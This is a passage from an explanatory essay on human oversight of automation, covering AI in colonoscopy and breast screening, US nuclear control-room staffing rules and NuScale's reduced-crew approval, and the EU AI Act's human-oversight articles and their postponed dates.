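AI in colonoscopy does not obviously save on staff, since a doctor still has to carry out every examination. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* finds no consensus on whether the software is cost-effective. Examinations take about nine seconds longer with it, and doctors remove 39% more of a usually harmless kind of polyp, which adds laboratory costs. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study links AI to a cut in doctors' training. If the Polish doctors did lose skill, it was through changes in everyday practice, as can happen to pilots even when their training stays the same.

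The saving is much clearer in breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every scan. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) used AI to decide whether each scan needed one reader or two, and to mark suspicious areas. This cut the number of readings by 44% without reducing the number of cancers found. Fewer readings help with a shortage of radiologists as well as cost. The trial shows that radiologists and AI work well together, but it did not measure how well radiologists read scans without AI after getting used to it, so it does not show whether the human backup remains as strong.

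Some hospitals already record how well individual doctors perform, which gives them one advantage over airlines. Norway's colonoscopy registry collects detection rates from ordinary examinations, and a hospital could use them to spot a doctor whose results are falling. Once doctors use AI in every examination, however, these rates measure the doctor and the software together. To keep checking how well doctors find polyps on their own, a hospital would have to turn the software off for some patients, who might then be more likely to have a polyp missed.

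### Nuclear control rooms

US rules govern both the size and the training of nuclear operating crews. In March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania misread what was happening in the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded in 1983 with a rule setting a minimum number of licensed operators for every shift. One running reactor needs at least four, and two that share a control room need at least five. The NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* gives the background to the rule.

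Part 55 of the NRC's regulations governs how operators stay qualified. To keep a licence active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter. Operators take a practical test every year, usually on a simulator of their own control room, and a written exam at least every two years. The standard programme lists tasks they must practise every year or two, including controlling the steam generators by hand and responding to a loss of coolant. A plant can replace this list with an NRC-approved programme based on an analysis of the job.

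These rules go further than the US rules for airlines, which set no minimum for hand-flying on ordinary flights. Operators still get little practice on quiet shifts, so they have to get the rest in the simulator.

A control-room post is expensive because someone has to fill it for all 168 hours of the week. If each operator spends 32 hours a week on shift and the rest of their working time in training, one post takes just over five people. Removing three posts would save about 16 jobs, or $4m a year at a hypothetical $250,000 per job. The incentive to cut posts is especially strong for small reactors, which produce less electricity to cover the cost of each operator.

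NuScale, a US company that designs small reactors, wanted to run up to 12 of them from one control room. At the staffing ratio for two conventional reactors, that would take 30 operators. In 2015 the company proposed six, according to NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023). The staffing rule did not provide for so many reactors in one control room, so NuScale needed a special arrangement. In 2020 it asked the NRC to approve a crew of three.

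The smaller crew would also have no shift technical advisor, an engineer who helps operators assess an accident. The NRC's staff had earlier supported keeping this post. According to the NRC, NuScale argued that its control room had better displays, its design relied less on operators' actions, and supervisors were now better qualified than when the post began.

NuScale had to support its staffing plans with evidence, so it carried out two validation exercises. For the six-person plan, it measured how two trained crews performed in a series of scenarios on its control-room simulator, the NRC reports. The NRC's staff accepted the three-person plan in 2021.

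NuScale ran the tests itself, used only two crews, which is too few to reveal a rare mistake, and had no operating plant to learn from. Freshly trained crews who expect something to go wrong may also perform better than crews who have had ten uneventful years. Still, NuScale had to show that its reactor required less of its operators before a plant could employ fewer of them, whereas Uber removed its second operator without having to persuade anyone outside the company.

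The case also shows a drawback of fixed staffing numbers. A staffing table written for large reactors in 1983 could require a plant with a safer design to employ people it does not need, and the cost might keep that design off the market. The NRC's newer guidance lets reviewers consider other sources of engineering expertise in place of a dedicated advisor.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

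The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers many fields, and its rules on human oversight are much less specific. They apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. The rules don't apply to self-driving cars, which the Act leaves to EU vehicle law.

Article 14 is mainly about design. The company that develops a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

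Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. Neither article specifies how much training is necessary, or requires overseers to take a test or practise working without the system. An employer could give its staff one short course and claim to have complied. A regulator might reply that people who can no longer judge a case unaided are not competent to oversee the software, but the Act contains no standard for measuring that.

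These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until the new dates, organisations can decide how to prepare their overseers, unless another law applies.

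The Act sets a minimum number of people in only one case. When a system identifies someone remotely, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database, at least two competent and trained people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities on the grounds that the requirement is disproportionate. For every other high-risk use, an organisation that has two people checking the system's output can cut back to one without breaching a minimum set by the Act.
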